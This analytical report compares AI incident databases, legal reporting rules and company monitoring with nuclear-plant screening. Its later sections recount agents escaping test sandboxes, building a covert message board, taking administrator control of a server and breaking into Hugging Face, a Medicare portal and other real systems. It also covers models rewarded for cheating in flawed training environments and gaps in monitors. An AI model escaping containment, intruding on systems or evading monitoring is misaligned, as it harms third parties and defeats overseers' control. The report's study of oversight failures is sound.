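In *Assessing Several Non-Traditional Data Sources for Value in Aviation Safety*, Oza, Stephens and colleagues (2022) proposed but did not test similar methods for NASA's confidential reports, which have a few broad categories, such as altitude deviations. They also had human factors experts observe six meetings in which an airline's review committee questioned crews about their reports. They argued that the experts were valuable because they recognised one underlying cause in events that crews had described differently.

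Software that compares wording is likely to have trouble linking reports that describe the same underlying problem in different words. It might have connected the two flange leaks in the IAEA's example, since both reports would have mentioned broken bolts. It would have been less likely to connect the General Motors complaints about stalling with those about airbags, which had the same cause but little wording in common.

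Matching reports of the same event is easier. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (Russo, Orlando and colleagues, 2025) tested this on the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures whose editors link each new report to an incident by hand. The data covered 815 incidents and 3,805 reports. The software turned each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings had similar numbers, then ranked the incidents by how closely they matched a report.

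For 475 test reports, the best model put the right incident in its top three 98.2% of the time, compared with 58.4% for a standard keyword method. When the researchers instead added training reports in the order they had arrived, the model's top-three accuracy dipped to 88.3% partway through, then reached 95.3% with the full training set.

Every test report belonged to an incident already in the database, so the experiment didn't show whether the software could recognise a new one. The software always returns a list of the closest matches, even when none is right, so an editor in a hurry could file the first report of a new incident under an old one. The researchers have not yet tested the software with the database's editors, who might catch such mistakes or might come to trust the list too much.

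### Rating the severity of AI incidents

The AI Incident Tracker at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology uses a language model to classify incidents from the same database. For the *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two experts independently classified ten incidents in five ways, including by the severity of the harm and by the risk level under the European Union's AI Act. The experts then agreed on an answer for each, and the team compared the answers of eight language models with theirs.

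The experts often disagreed. On a version of kappa that penalises large disagreements more than small ones, they scored only 0.31 for severity and 0.56 for the legal risk level. With the original instructions, several models matched or exceeded the experts' level of agreement on three of the five classifications, including severity. Four of the eight models did worse than chance on the legal risk level.

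The team then asked one of the models, Claude Opus 4.6, to study the disagreements and suggest clearer instructions. With these, Opus 4.6 matched or exceeded the experts' level of agreement on all five. But the team tested the instructions on the same ten incidents it had used to improve them, so the model might do worse on new ones. MIT plans a larger study and will set some incidents aside to test the model.

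The comparison also favours the models, because the experts were scored on how often they agreed with each other and the models on how often they agreed with the experts' joint answer. Suppose two experts choose the same category in 60% of cases and settle the rest equally often in each expert's favour. Each expert then agrees with the joint answer 80% of the time. A model that agrees with it 70% of the time would score higher than the experts' 60%, despite doing worse than either of them.

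If severity ratings decide which incidents get further study, low agreement between experts is a bigger problem than any small difference between models. A model can at least give consistent ratings, though they may be wrong. Opus 4.6 gave the same answer on repeated runs 94% of the time, compared with 69% for the least consistent model.

### Reading everything does not mean investigating more

The benefit of software that can read every report depends on what share staff already read. A nuclear plant's staff already read all its reports, so a model adds nothing to the share read. England's national clinicians read only 1–2% of patient safety reports, so a model could make a big difference by looking for hazards among the rest.

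But those clinicians would still have to choose which reports to read. With two million reports a year and a specificity of 95%, a model would produce about 100,000 false alarms, three times as many reports as the team now reads. They could raise the threshold until the number of flagged reports was manageable, but the model would then miss more of the reports it should flag. Even if they read no more reports than they do now, they would probably still find more new hazards than they do by reading mainly reports of severe harm.

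A plant could also use the time it saves on screening to investigate more reports. Suppose the invented plant with 5,000 reports has a six-person committee that meets for an hour every working day. Replacing the committee completely with a model would free about 1,500 hours a year. If each root cause analysis takes 100 hours (also an invented figure), the plant could do 15 more, raising the total from 50 to 65 and the share of reports investigated to root cause from 1% to 1.3%. The saving could be larger, because preparing for the meetings also takes time.

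Plants may prefer to use automation to save money. Krome and colleagues promote their software as a way to save the equivalent of several full-time staff. EPRI notes that some plants will instead spend the saved time on their most serious reports. It also warns that some systems deliberately propose too many corrective actions, because staff find it easier to delete one than to write one, so automation can also create work.

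The most promising use of software may come before screening. De Costa and colleagues suggest a chatbot that would ask for more detail while a worker is still writing a vague report. After the first flange leak in the IAEA's example, it could have asked about the torque wrench immediately, but the worker would still have needed to feel safe answering.

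## AI incident databases and official reporting channels

A nuclear plant's reports come from its own staff, who often describe near misses. Public databases of AI incidents rely mainly on news articles, usually about harm that has already happened. A few governments also require companies to report serious AI incidents, but these requirements are new and most apply only after someone has been hurt. Many events never reach either kind of channel, so no one there can screen them.

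### How a report enters the AI Incident Database

In the AI Incident Database, the public collection that Russo and colleagues used to test their matching software, a "report" is a source document and an "incident" is the event that one or more reports describe. Anyone can submit a report. By 2024, 96 named people had done so, and the database held more than 3,300 reports from 1,200 websites, according to *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024). Most of the top contributors came from civil society, not from AI companies or governments, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025).

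Submissions wait in a queue until an editor reads them. According to an undated preview of the AI Incident Database home page, editors process fully detailed submissions before bare links. This saves work, but it orders the queue by how complete the form is rather than how serious the event was. A link to an article about a death could wait behind a detailed form about a false legal citation.

Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, give editors five questions for deciding whether a report describes an incident:

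- Is there a specific event, and not just a general risk or trend?
- Can the editor identify an AI system that was involved, even if the exact model is unknown?
- Would the harm probably have happened in much the same way without the AI system?
- Was there harm, or a credible chain of events that nearly led to harm?
- Does at least one source support the essential facts?

A report that describes a hazard but no qualifying event can be entered as an "issue". McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022) wrote in *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* that, two years after the public launch, a backlog of issues had built up in the review queue because they didn't meet the criteria for incidents. The separate category gives editors a place for these reports, much as a nuclear plant sends minor events to trending.

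The editors' guide doesn't give the number of submissions received, rejected or awaiting review. The AI Incident Database's *Apps and Summaries* lists a page for reviewing submissions, but a list of waiting reports would not show how many the editors had already rejected.

### Safeguards that work leave no record

The database accepts near misses only if something outside the AI system prevented the harm. For example, a robot's dangerous movement qualifies if a nearby worker cuts the power, but usually doesn't if the robot detects the abnormal movement and shuts itself down.

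This rule keeps routine safety stops out of a database about harm, but it also excludes information that a nuclear regulator would want. An automatic reactor shutdown shows that a built-in safeguard worked, yet the NRC screens such events for risk, and it counted the one at Browns Ferry as a precursor. Suppose an AI agent tries to delete a company's customer records 500 times in a month, and a permission check blocks every attempt. The database would normally record no incident, even though a single failure of that check would let the agent delete the records.

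Atherton and McGregor also exclude most mistakes that nobody acts on. A legal citation that a chatbot made up becomes an incident when a lawyer files it in court, but not if a colleague catches it in a draft. A service outage doesn't count just because thousands of people complain. These limits are reasonable for a small group of editors working from public sources. In a nuclear plant, though, an error caught in a draft would be a low-level event, and trending might show that the same office catches a similar error every week.

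### Cases that are hard to count

Some events pass the five questions but don't fit neatly into one record. Paeth and colleagues group the difficulties under timing, repetition, harm to society and missing facts.

The Dutch childcare benefits scandal shows why incidents can be hard to date and count. A discriminatory algorithm contributed to false accusations of tax fraud, and many of the accused families lost children to foster care. It is unclear when the algorithm entered the process or when the harm ended. Editors recorded the scandal as one incident, though they could have recorded a separate one for every family. A deepfake (realistic fake media made with AI) that targeted Olena Zelenska, the wife of Ukraine's president, is also one incident, so the two count equally in any total.

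Repeated incidents are a problem because one system can fail many people in the same way. Sources sometimes group a dozen or more car crashes in one investigation without enough detail to tell them apart. The editors use the category "variant" for a separate event with the same system, similar causes and similar harm. Even a rare error in a chatbot with millions of users could produce thousands of variants, most of which nobody would submit.

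Harm to society may have no identifiable victim. One database entry concerns YouTube's recommendations, which reportedly showed more videos about election fraud to people who already doubted the result. The editors included it but found such cases the hardest to analyse and compare.

Facts about an incident can be missing because a company keeps them private, or because its logs are incomplete or were destroyed. Paeth and colleagues therefore expect gaps even where the law requires reporting.

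The 2026 guide settles some of these questions. For example, editors may now create one record for a disinformation campaign and another for a notable event within it. The separate record helps people find the event, but anyone counting incidents would count the event twice.

### What follows acceptance

For an accepted incident, an editor usually writes one paragraph of about 500 characters and tags the developer, the organisation using the system, the people harmed and the system itself. Staff at nuclear plants would call this coding rather than in-depth review.

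In 2024, when the database held over 750 incidents, researchers had classified 214 of them (at most 29%) by type of harm and 188 (at most 25%) by technical cause. Classification by technical cause is closer to in-depth review, because classifiers record what the system was for, how it worked and why it failed, and mark each answer as "known" or "potential".

A quarter is a much larger share than the 1.4% of event reports that received a detailed risk analysis from the NRC's precursor programme in 2019, but the researchers had only public accounts to work from. They generally couldn't question the operators, read the logs or run the system again, whereas every report reaching the NRC already contained the plant's own investigation. The database has also grown since then, and by July 2026 nobody had applied any of the classification schemes it hosts to all of its incidents, according to *Open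 Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026). The language model behind MIT's tracker can classify incidents much faster, but it can't recover facts missing from the sources.

### The OECD's automated monitor

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, launched an AI incident monitor in 2023. Its software searches the web for news about AI incidents and classifies what it finds, so no one has to submit a report.

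OECD's *AI-Powered Vibe Coding Overwhelms Apple's App Store Review Process* (2026), a record from April 2026, describes a screening problem. Submissions to Apple's App Store rose by 84% as people used AI tools to write software from plain-language descriptions, and some developers waited up to 30 days for approval. The record includes a label for AI-generated text, an explanation of why the event counts as an incident or hazard, and a disclaimer that it does not represent the OECD's official views.

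The AI Incident Database might well have rejected the same story, because its editors treat ordinary delays as inconvenience unless someone documents a serious consequence. A researcher who compared totals from the two collections would partly be comparing their inclusion rules. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, criticised AI incident databases in general for conflicting definitions that make comparable research difficult.

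Automation can remove the queue, but software that reads the news will still miss whatever journalists don't cover.

### Self-driving cars in the press and in California's records

Self-driving cars offer a rare chance to compare press coverage with compulsory reports. Companies that test them on California's public roads must report every collision to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles within ten days, and their mileage every year. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared these collision reports with the AI Incident Database. Sean McGregor, a co-author of the paper, also co-wrote the database's editorial guide, so he had no obvious reason to want a result unflattering to the database.

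From July 2014 to February 2025, the database recorded 75 self-driving incidents, based on 565 media reports. The mean reporting delay was 170 days, but a few very late reports can raise a mean greatly, so the typical delay may have been much shorter.

The comparison with California runs from January 2019 to February 2025. (The paper calls this 85 months, but those dates span 74.) The database never had more than four incidents in a month, while California had as many as 22 collisions. In 46 months the database had no incidents, although companies reported at least one collision to California every month. The correlation between the two series was 0.12, where 1 would mean they rose and fell together perfectly. Shifting one series by up to six months raised the correlation to at most 0.20, so slow reporting doesn't explain the mismatch.

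The researchers also used a statistical method to find the dates when each series moved to a new level:

| California's collision reports | AI Incident Database |
|---|---|
| April 2020 | No shift |
| February 2021 | February 2021 |
| December 2021 | No shift |
| No shift | October 2022 |
| August 2023 | No shift |
| November 2024 | November 2024 |

Only two of California's five shifts appear in the database. Abraham and colleagues suggest that the missing three reflect changes to testing during the pandemic and the suspension of Cruise, a self-driving company. The suspension is a doubtful explanation for August 2023, because the incident that led to Cruise's withdrawal didn't happen until that October.

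The two sources cover somewhat different incidents. The database includes some incidents outside California and some involving Teslas under human supervision, while California's rule covers even minor collisions. A database of newsworthy events could include every serious crash and still fail to track the monthly number of minor ones. The result shows that press-based counts are a poor guide to how often these cars crash, but it doesn't show that the database missed the most important crashes.

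Most of the missing self-driving car collisions probably never reached the editors, either because no journalist wrote about them or because nobody submitted the article. The editors are unlikely to have rejected hundreds of them, since such a collision ordinarily counts as an incident under the current guide.

Researchers who read the individual reports identified turning points better than the statistical method did. Using the database and their knowledge of the industry, they picked out Waymo's first incident in California in 2016, Cruise's arrival there in 2022 and its withdrawal in 2023. These events were easier to recognise because the researchers already knew what had happened afterwards.

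### What companies must report

Legal duties could fill some of the gaps left by the press. Sidhu and colleagues compare the definitions and deadlines in the European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models):

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Events that companies must report | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment | Theft of or tampering with a model's weights that causes death or injury; harm from a catastrophic risk; loss of control that causes death or injury; some cases of a model deceiving its developer |
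| Who receives the report | National regulators | California Office of Emergency Services |
| Deadline | Two days for critical infrastructure, ten for a death, 15 otherwise | 15 days, or 24 hours to an appropriate authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |

The final version of New York's RAISE Act uses California's definition. An earlier version set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to a Mondaq article from April 2026, so it has not yet produced any reports. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the EU has postponed its requirements for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028. This will probably delay most serious-incident reports too.

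The European Commission has published a separate reporting template for general-purpose models that could cause large-scale harm. Its code of practice for these models is also relevant to which logs providers should keep, and investigators would need those logs later.

Wei and Heim found many proposals for AI incident reporting at the US federal level, but no general duty to report, as of July 2025. Bills in Congress would have set up or explored voluntary reporting through NIST, the agency that runs the software flaw database. White House memoranda had required government contractors to report serious AI incidents, but only to the agencies concerned. China was further ahead, having required generative AI providers since 2023 to give users a way to report problems and to notify the government of illegal content.

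The EU's definition leaves out near misses. California's covers some, but only under its last category, which requires that a model use deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and materially increase catastrophic risk. Suppose a model copies itself to an outside server and staff delete the copy an hour later. Nobody is hurt, so the event isn't a reportable loss of control. The company might still have to report it if the model hid what it was doing, but probably not if the model acted openly through a badly configured account, even though the next model could use the same account to escape.

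Reporting thresholds based on severe harm can exclude nearly all incidents. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which less than 1% of reported safety incidents caused major harm and 82% caused none. AI incidents may not follow the same pattern, but if they did even roughly, a law limited to deaths and serious injuries would capture very few of the kinds of events that nuclear plants learn from.

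Companies can also take advantage of how a threshold is worded. Some US states exempted encrypted data from their breach-reporting rules, and companies then didn't report breaches in which thieves also took the encryption key. States that closed this loophole saw 13.1% fewer consumer complaints about data breaches. An AI developer deciding whether a model's behaviour "materially" increased catastrophic risk has much more room for interpretation than a company deciding whether its data was encrypted.

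### After a report reaches an agency

California's SB 53 requires the Office of Emergency Services to review reports from developers but lets it choose whether to review those from the public. The public's reports are more likely to describe something that a company preferred not to disclose. For either group, "review" could mean anything from reading a page to a months-long investigation.

In the EU, companies will do much of the investigation. Under the Commission's template, they first report what went wrong and the likely cause, then give the definitive root causes in a final report. US nuclear plants similarly send a quick notification followed by a fuller account. This approach can work well if the regulator has engineers who can tell when a company's explanation is incomplete.

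Sidhu and colleagues list the purpose of these reports as an open problem. A report could contain enough information for someone to work out the cause of an event, or it could only flag the event for investigation. They also list whether organisations should standardise triage. The purpose of the reports needs to be settled first, because a form meant only to flag events won't contain enough information for a screener to judge how serious the underlying fault was.

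Wei and Heim studied reporting systems in nine US industries and compared them on seven features, from who reports to what happens afterwards. The follow-up actions they list are sharing information with other organisations, disclosing it publicly, auditing the company and taking regulatory action. They say that learning from an incident requires someone to investigate and analyse it, then develop a fix, apply it and check that it works. They judge that this process is not yet mature for AI.

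One reporting system probably can't be used both to punish companies and to learn from their incidents, because a company that expects a fine will report as little as the law allows. NASA's aviation system avoids this by keeping reports away from the regulator, but a similar system for US railways attracted only 23 of about 800 companies. AI developers compete fiercely and have been reluctant to share technical details, so they might stay away too.

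Widening the duty to report would increase the need for screening. Some researchers want companies to report every AI incident and near miss. Fewer incidents would then go unreported, but Sidhu and colleagues note the burden on the authorities receiving the reports, particularly if staff must review each one by hand. A small team could investigate ten reports a year, but with 10,000 it would have to choose which to examine in depth, as NASA and England's health service do, and it would have less experience of which reports tend to matter.

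The nuclear power industry filters safety reports in stages, from the plant to the national regulator to the IAEA. Wei and Heim suggest that the AI industry could use similar stages. The company stage would have to come first, because companies can't send a national office a well-chosen selection of near misses if they don't collect them.

### Where the loss occurs, compared with nuclear power

In October 2025, the AI Incident Database contained 1,200 incidents worldwide, across all years. A single reactor at one of the best-performing nuclear plants records more events than that in a year. The comparison shows that AI has no public equivalent of the nuclear industry's large collection of minor reports, but it can't show how many AI incidents are missing because the reporting thresholds are very different.

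Most incidents missing from public databases were probably never reported to them. California's collisions are the best evidence, and journalists follow that area closely. Atherton and McGregor expect harm inside private organisations to be underrepresented. A company may never notice that its hiring software wrongly rejects applicants, and the applicants may not know that software was involved.

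There is also a triage gap, but it is smaller and harder to measure. In 2022, some issues remained in the review queue because they didn't meet the criteria for incidents, and in 2024 about three-quarters of accepted incidents had no classification by technical cause. More people could classify more incidents, but they still couldn't ask a worker what had happened, which is how the missing torque wrenches were discovered in the IAEA's example.

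It is too early to separate the two losses for the official channels. California's SB 53 requires annual summaries of the incidents that the Office of Emergency Services has reviewed, starting in 2027. The office must review every developer's report, so its review rate for those will nominally be 100%. To compare the office with the NRC, outsiders would also need to know how many reviews went beyond reading the report and how many reports from the public went unread.

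Even good figures from agencies would cover only a small part of what people report. In a European Commission poll that Wei and Heim cite, consumers with a product problem told the retailer or service provider 81% of the time, the manufacturer 26% and a government agency 10%. If AI users behave similarly, most of their reports go to the companies that run the systems.

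## How AI companies handle reports and flags

An AI company can learn about a problem from monitoring software, user complaints, outsiders who report flaws, or its own staff. Monitoring software differs most from the reporting systems in other industries, because nobody has to notice a problem or decide to report it. The software scans conversations, or the logs of agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves), and flags whatever looks dangerous or forbidden.

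A company can miss a warning in its own logs because the monitoring software wasn't running and so raised no flag, because nobody read the log, or because somebody read it and misjudged it. These failures need different remedies, since more monitoring doesn't help much if people dismiss what it finds.

### What monitors read and when people step in

AI companies use automated systems to do most of the reading. According to AI News, OpenAI has a monitoring system, built on its GPT-5.4 Thinking model, that reads the logs of tens of millions of agent interactions. In-depth review begins only when a person looks into a flag.

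OpenAI and Anthropic both monitored selectively. OpenAI concentrated on the internal use of its most advanced models and on their main training runs, which it considered the riskiest work, and left out some other runs in which models used tools. According to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic monitored some high-risk tests of its models as they ran, but generally had software review only a sample of test transcripts afterwards. The post doesn't give the sample's size. Choosing what to monitor by expected risk resembles how NIST handles its published list of software flaws, and both approaches can miss serious problems if the risk is misjudged.

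According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the classifiers that should stop a model from helping anyone build a biological weapon were off for these chats from May 2025 to April 2026. They therefore flagged none of the chats for review, even if some were dangerous.

OpenAI's newer monitoring works in stages. According to OpenAI, small classifiers inspect a model's internal activity for every token (a word or part of a word) it produces and pass anything suspicious to larger automated investigators. This keeps costs down, but the later stages examine only what the first stage passes on.

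In an August 2026 technical report, OpenAI said it aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes after a monitor detects something worrying. The most severe alerts page someone at any hour. If those staff can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

A nuclear screening committee needs a reason to order an investigation, but under this rule OpenAI's staff must now stop unless they have a reason not to. Anthropic went further in its internal cybersecurity tests, where a classifier blocks a suspicious action before it happens, ends the task, and then alerts a person. Both rules make sense where a false alarm only interrupts a test, but they would be much harder to apply to paying customers.

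### Three incidents by date

Both companies adopted these rules after incidents in the summer of 2026. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic then discovered that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during tests. OpenAI later found that one of its agents had opened non-public files on a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme.

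| | Hugging Face | Anthropic's tests | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event | 11–13 July | From April | 18 June |
| Company identified it | 20 July | 24 July | By 12 August |
| Company told those affected | 20 July | 27 July | 10 September |
| Public disclosure | 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI | 30 July | 24 September by the Australian government |

### Hugging Face: warnings that staff had read

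OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, using a set of tasks called ExploitGym. The models worked as agents in sandboxes, computers that were supposed to be sealed off from the internet. Agents that couldn't solve their tasks broke out and looked for the answers, some of which they expected to find at Hugging Face.

When Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July, OpenAI did not recognise it as the work of its own agents. The next day it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether OpenAI's data was affected. On 19 July an alert about unusual activity on its own systems led OpenAI to investigate, and a day later staff connected the two cases when they found stolen credentials that Hugging Face had already replaced.

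Staff had seen parts of the problem much earlier. OpenAI describes three occasions:

- In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and saw agents reaching the internet without permission. The agents had built the board on Artifactory, a server that was there to supply them with software.
- On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged agents probing the internal network. Responders traced this to an ExploitGym test and found that the agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a route to other systems. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.
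- On 5 July, after Artifactory had crashed, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of it. They took it offline and closed the route the agents had used. Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July, and by the next day the agents had a new message board and were back on the internet.

People read the records, but OpenAI doesn't explain why the on-call staff let the test continue on 27 June, two weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face. A hacking test is supposed to produce activity that looks like hacking, so once the responders had traced the alert to ExploitGym, they may have thought it was fully explained, just as overtightening seemed to explain the first flange leak in the IAEA's example.

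The failure on 5 July was different. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders responsible for that response did not understand that there was a message board or why it mattered. Responders had found the board eight days earlier. Nuclear screening committees routinely ask whether a similar event has happened before. Asking this in July would have turned up both the June alert and the May sighting, if someone had recorded them where the July team could search. Without that history, the outage looked like a security hole that needed closing.

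Press accounts differed on how much these signs meant. Axios' headline, *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), claims only that there were signs. The Next Web's headline, *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, attributes a stronger claim to the company. In its technical report, OpenAI conceded only that, with hindsight, some of the signals could have triggered an earlier response.

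The agents that attacked Hugging Face escaped through a different flaw from the ones OpenAI had just fixed, and they found it within about a day of the tests resuming. Stopping one test in June therefore probably would not have prevented the attack. Suspending all such tests until someone understood why agents kept escaping might have prevented it, but that would have required an in-depth review rather than a repair.

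OpenAI also claims that its current monitoring, which reads the chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out as it works), would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in. The claim is plausible because the agents discussed their plans openly. But OpenAI had used what it learned from the investigation to improve the monitor's recall for these kinds of behaviour. Like MIT's test of its instructions on the same ten incidents that had shaped them, this test doesn't show how well the monitor would work on new cases, and it could do worse on a new kind of attack. A page is also useful only if someone acts on it, so the new rule on pausing would have mattered more on 27 June, when staff already had an alert and knew it was genuine.

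### Anthropic: transcripts that nobody had checked

OpenAI's incident disclosure on 21 July 2026 prompted Anthropic to search old cybersecurity tests for cases in which its Claude models had reached the internet. Anthropic began the search on 23 July, stopped all cybersecurity tests that day, and had identified three incidents by the next day (Anthropic, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026).

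Irregular, a company that runs tests for AI developers, had left the internet connection open because of a misunderstanding with Anthropic, so the models had not needed to break out. Anthropic's instructions told the models they had no internet access. In the most serious incident, the made-up target company shared a name with a real website. Claude attacked the real company and reached a database with several hundred rows of its data.

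The incidents involved six of the 141,006 test runs that Anthropic reviewed, or about one in 23,500, which makes sampling a very weak safeguard. A random 1% sample of these runs would have had about a 6% chance of including any of the six. A 10% sample would have had a 47% chance, but only about a 1 in 300 chance of including at least one run from each of the three incidents, because four of the six runs came from a single incident.

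The two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not detected the intrusions either. In another incident, Claude published a malicious package on PyPI, a public library of Python software. PyPI's security systems removed it after about an hour, but 15 real systems had already run it. Nobody traced the package to Anthropic until the company found it in its own records.

In a letter to Anthropic, the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, pointed out that the earliest incident went undetected for about three months and that nothing suggested Anthropic's own systems would ever have caught it. The criticism seems fair, because the transcripts had existed since April and the search took about two days once somebody ordered it. Checking whether a sealed test had any contact with the internet is also an obvious step, although Anthropic might reply that it knew what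 to search for only after OpenAI's disclosure.

Anthropic later acknowledged that its pre-release audits had not revealed misalignment this severe. It has since added a test task with no permitted solution, to see whether a model breaks the rules when it is stuck.

Anthropic's reviewers also misjudged flags on the simulated tasks used to train models, which developers call environments. A badly built environment can reward a model for cheating. Software checks the environments, and a person decides what to do about each flag. By spring 2026, Anthropic was producing environments faster than it could vet them. It froze changes for about a month in April and flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for problems such as broken tasks or rewards for cheating.

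Anthropic found that human reviewers had wrongly dismissed some flags as false alarms, so flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have. It is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag. It doesn't give the number of wrong dismissals, which would show how far to trust the reviewers. Anthropic must have rechecked at least some dismissed flags to find this, so it could presumably start checking a sample of them regularly.

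### Medicare: found late and reported later

OpenAI asked an agent to research spending on medicine. The agent failed to get non-public data from one Australian agency, then broke into a Medicare statistics portal and retrieved both public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives the date as 19 June, but it was still 18 June in the United States.

No one read the record of the breach for up to 55 days. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after a review of billions of past agent runs that followed the Hugging Face attack. The company then chose to wait another 29 days before telling Services Australia, the government agency that runs the portal.

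In October, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry that the second delay occurred because OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts first, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. He said he now thought it better to share partial information than to wait. US nuclear plants avoid this choice by sending a short notification first.

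Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained publicly about the late notice, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). But some of the delay was on the Australian side. OpenAI sent its email at 2.42 a.m. on 10 September to an address the public can use to report security problems. Information Age, citing documents tabled in parliament, reports that staff check the inbox once a day but didn't notice the email until the afternoon of 11 September, almost 36 hours later. They began to validate the claim after the weekend and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office heard nine days after the email arrived.

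OpenAI's report may have looked like an ordinary tip from a researcher, because it described a "security vulnerability" that one of its models had "identified". A screener would have had to read further to learn that the model had used the flaw to read files on a government server. A phone call to a named official would have avoided the queue.

Kwon agreed at the hearing that the breach might never have come to light without the email, and Albanese said the government would examine why its own systems had not detected it. A regulator that relies on victims to report such events would have received no report in this case.

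OpenAI has since widened its search and is going through its agents' tests back to November 2025, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). Information Age reports that the search involves about 50 petabytes of data, uses some 7,000 processors and costs more than $500,000 a day, and that OpenAI has informed over 100 organisations worldwide of security incidents involving its agents. That number roughly indicates how much the original monitoring missed, but it doesn't measure recall, because one incident can affect several organisations, some incidents may have been trivial, and the search was still under way.

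### Reports from partners, users and staff

The companies also received warnings from outside. OpenAI later disclosed that Irregular had told it on 29 July about a misconfigured test in which a fictional target had the name of a real domain and OpenAI's models had reached the internet. The fault sounds very much like the one in Anthropic's tests, and Anthropic had notified Irregular two days earlier, so Irregular had probably started checking its work for other clients. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported on 4 August that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during the institute's own testing.

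News of the problem therefore passed from OpenAI to Anthropic, then to Irregular, and back to OpenAI within about a week. That was fast, but it depended on OpenAI's decision to publish. The AI industry had no equivalent of INPO, which analyses events for the whole US nuclear industry, to pass the warning on if OpenAI had not published.

Irregular and the institute know how these models work and had records of the tests, while a user who complains about a strange or dangerous answer usually has only the conversation. Still, complaints can reveal problems that no monitor was looking for, much as a worker's free-text report can describe a failure that fits none of the plant's codes. Unlike NASA, an AI company may still have the full conversation and be able to check what the user left out.

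Staff are the remaining source of reports. Their observations can easily get lost, as happened after an internal team saw the message board in late May. At a nuclear plant, a condition report would have taken the sighting to the screening committee without the worker having to know who needed it. OpenAI is now building a protocol to triage and escalate misbehaviour noticed by employees as well as misbehaviour detected by monitors. If it works, the security team should have a researcher's report from May available to them in July.

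### Tumbler Ridge and the privacy of users

Deciding how to act on a flag is harder when the flag concerns a person. Before the 2026 shooting at Tumbler Ridge in Canada, OpenAI reportedly banned a user's account but did not refer the user to the police. If so, the company had flagged and reviewed the account and found the activity serious enough for a ban, but applied a higher threshold for involving the police.

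Lowering the threshold for police referrals would catch more future attackers, but it would also refer many more people who pose no threat. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an AI company bans 10,000 accounts a year for violent content, and that ten of those users will later attack someone. Under a strict rule, the company refers 100 users to the police, including four of the ten. Under a looser rule, it refers 3,000, including eight of the ten. The looser rule refers four more future attackers and 2,896 more people who would never have hurt anyone.

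Someone reads those people's private conversations, and police may come to their door because they were writing a story or having a bad night. People who know this can happen, including some who want help with violent thoughts, may stop confiding in chatbots. The police would also have 3,000 referrals to sort instead of 100, so they would need their own screening process. If they gave each referral less attention, they could overlook some of the eight.

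The case for a lower threshold is that the police can check whether a user owns guns or has threatened people before, while the company usually has only the text. If the company waits until the text alone proves that an attack is imminent, it makes the final decision with less information than the police could get. NHTSA's staff were in a similar position when they judged airbag complaints without understanding how the ignition switch affected airbags.

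Having a small specialist group examine borderline cases before anyone contacts the police might be a better compromise than simply lowering the threshold. An outside panel could also review a random sample of banned accounts that the company did not refer to the police. Like Minnesota's reviews of child protection reports, this would show whether staff had applied the threshold correctly, but not how many dangerous people fell below it.

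None of this excuses the delays in the other cases. Anthropic's test transcripts and most of OpenAI's agent logs contained no private customer conversations, so the companies could have read all of these without intruding on anyone. Cost and attention limited how much they read.

### Compared with a nuclear plant's screen

Nuclear plants have had written screening criteria for decades. In August 2026 OpenAI was still developing its own list of behaviours that staff must escalate. Its examples are attempts to get around a boundary, unauthorised cooperation between agents, and breaking through another company's security. All three describe recent incidents, so the list may be weak on new kinds of incident. An important strength is that the first example includes failed attempts. On 8 May an agent tried and failed to reach the internet through Artifactory. Under the new criteria someone should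 review such a failure, whereas the AI Incident Database would normally exclude it because a safeguard worked.

A mixed committee might have helped on 5 July. The responders found and fixed a security problem, but a researcher who studied model behaviour would have been more likely to ask why agents on separate tasks were working together. OpenAI now accepts that such events need people from several specialities, and plans to specify which teams must take part in a response. Its existing cross-functional Safety Advisory Group assesses models and safeguards rather than sorting daily alerts.

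A committee alone would be too slow, though. The agents regained internet access on 8 July and broke into Hugging Face on 11 July, so the entire escape could easily have happened between weekly meetings. Someone on call has to be able to stop a test immediately. The committee would be most useful for reviewing, within a day or so, the alerts that on-call staff dismissed.

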